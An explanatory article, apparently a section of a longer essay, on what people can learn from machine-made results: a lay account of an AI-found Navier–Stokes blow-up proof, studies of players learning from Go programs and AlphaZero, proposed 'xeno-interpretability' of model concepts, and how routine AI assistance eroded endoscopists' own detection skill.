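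People can follow the idea behind the proof. It starts with a vortex that shrinks and spins faster as time 1 approaches. Whenever the time left falls to a hundredth of what it was, the guaranteed top speed rises slightly more than tenfold. The vortex doesn't satisfy the equations without an extra push in a ring around its core. That push becomes infinite at time 1, so a smooth outside force can't supply it.

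The fluid has to supply the missing push instead. The construction adds rapid ripples, called pulses, within the ring. The vortex's shear strengthens each pulse, and then viscosity damps it. A pulse's velocity averages to roughly zero, but the momentum it carries depends on products of velocities, which need not average to zero. So the pulses can provide the push.

There is a catch. Making a pulse a times as strong multiplies its push by a², which is never negative, so the pulses can push only within a limited range of directions. The vortex has to be designed so that the push it needs lies in that range. Later corrections may have to go the other way, and the construction gets round this by keeping the main pulses and adding small ones with the same pattern. Suppose a pulse of strength 10 gives a push of 100 and the equations need 97. A small pulse of strength −0.15 changes the total to

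(10 − 0.15)² = 100 − 3 + 0.0225 = 97.0225.

The middle term can have either sign, and the leftover error is tiny. Repeating the cycle makes that error small enough for a smooth force to absorb.

A mathematician who has grasped this can try it on another equation. Lei and Ren also connect it to earlier human work. Researchers had already used oscillations to produce a chosen average stress, and in a simplified model, the vortex strengthens the pulses under a condition that matches a known criterion for instability. Lei and Ren simplify some of the machine's steps and, in the first part, add a simpler linear model that explains the vortex's inner core more clearly. In August, in a passage Gamburd quotes, Timothy Gowers had proposed testing whether machine proofs use methods that are new and surprising but "with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural". On Lei and Ren's account, parts of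 this proof already look natural, but it is harder to say how much of the method is new.

Others have used the proof to learn something about the open problem that they could not have learned from a Lean verdict. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026), which Lei and Ren credit to Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, studies flows that share structural properties with OpenAI's solution. It proves that such a flow stays smooth if the force is analytic in space, a stricter condition than smoothness. A force of zero is analytic, so this kind of blow-up apparently cannot happen in a fluid with no force on it, and anyone hoping to settle the unforced problem by blow-up will have to look for a different structure.

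### Learning from games

Go players have had longer to learn from machines. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a Go program to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The players' decisions improved after superhuman programs appeared. They also made more moves that nobody had made before in the same position, and these new moves got better. This suggests they were doing more than memorising the openings that programs play most often. However, a program may overrate the moves of players who have trained with similar programs.

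Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to teach human players concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without human games. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from the ones it rejected. They kept only patterns that a weaker network could learn from examples and that were uncommon in human play. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and then tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

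Practice may explain some of the improvement, since the study had only four players and no control group. The researchers had also discarded any concept that the weaker network couldn't learn, so the result shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts but is little evidence of how many. Still, the grandmasters learned from examples without a verbal explanation, as people do with much of their own tacit skill, so experts may be able to pick up a machine's idea even if the machine can't explain it.

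### Concepts that people may not have

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that could be taught, while Pierucci and colleagues want to study those that can't be, and call this work xeno-interpretability. Researchers usually begin with a human concept, such as deception or refusal, and search for it inside a language model, so they are likely to miss any distinction that nobody has named. Pierucci and colleagues propose starting from the patterns inside the model instead, and giving each one a label and a record of its effects even if nobody can interpret it. They think this matters for safety because people who monitor models also rely on categories they can describe.

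To argue that there is something to find, Pierucci and colleagues start by counting. Finite descriptions can be put in a list, but the possible properties of an infinite space of internal states cannot, so most of those properties have no description. Even 300 states can be sorted into "yes" and "no" in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ ways, far more than anyone could ever describe. But nearly all of those ways are arbitrary lists that a model would have no use for, so, as Pierucci and colleagues accept, the count alone can't show that trained models use any of the properties that have no description.

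The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1974 that if we could not translate any of a supposed way of thinking, we would have no grounds for calling it one. This objection has less force against a model whose concepts mostly overlap with ours. Also, an experiment that alters a pattern gives evidence that the pattern does something, even before anyone interprets it.

A more serious difficulty is that people can learn new concepts. Pierucci and colleagues mention that Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, yet an English speaker can learn where the boundary lies. If researchers could collect enough examples of a strange pattern, they might learn to recognise it, as the grandmasters did, and it would then be a human concept. In Humphreys's terms, it would have been temporarily but not essentially opaque. Only distinctions with too many conditions for anyone to learn would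 stay alien, and people might never have more than a label and a list of effects for them.

### When the answer is enough

People often need only the answer. A pair of factors is equally useful however somebody found it. The many theorems that mathematicians had proved by assuming the Riemann hypothesis now hold without that assumption, whether or not anyone understands the proof of the hypothesis. In Hong and Page's relay, the next solver takes over the best answer so far without needing to know how the previous solver reached it.

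An answer helps a group with one problem, though, while a new heuristic can help with every later problem of the same kind. The pairing trick is more useful than the number 5,050 to anyone who expects to add up other lists. Whether understanding a machine's proof is worth months of effort therefore depends on how many related problems remain and whether the machine could solve those too.

A machine proof can sometimes help lead to another before people understand either. Before the Navier–Stokes result, nearly 100 of OpenAI's agents spent about 50 hours proving that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can also blow up. OpenAI gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. The staff also moved more agents to Navier–Stokes because the Euler result made it look promising. They needed to know that the agents had solved the Euler problem to make that decision,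 but they didn't need to know how.

Peter Sarnak doubts that machines can keep proving theorems without human theories. According to Gamburd, Sarnak proposes testing this by giving a prover a famous conjecture but no outside data or theory, and expects it to fail on most theorems whose proofs depend on concepts that mathematicians developed over generations. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so their success doesn't test his prediction. If Sarnak is right, machines will still need people who understand mathematics well enough to invent new theories.

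The need for understanding is clearer where no exact check exists, because people then have to judge the answer themselves, and that skill can fade. Chuma and colleagues cite a 2025 study of experienced endoscopists, who look for growths in the bowel. After a few months of routine AI assistance, they detected fewer growths when working without it than they had before. Doctors would need that same skill to catch the AI's mistakes.
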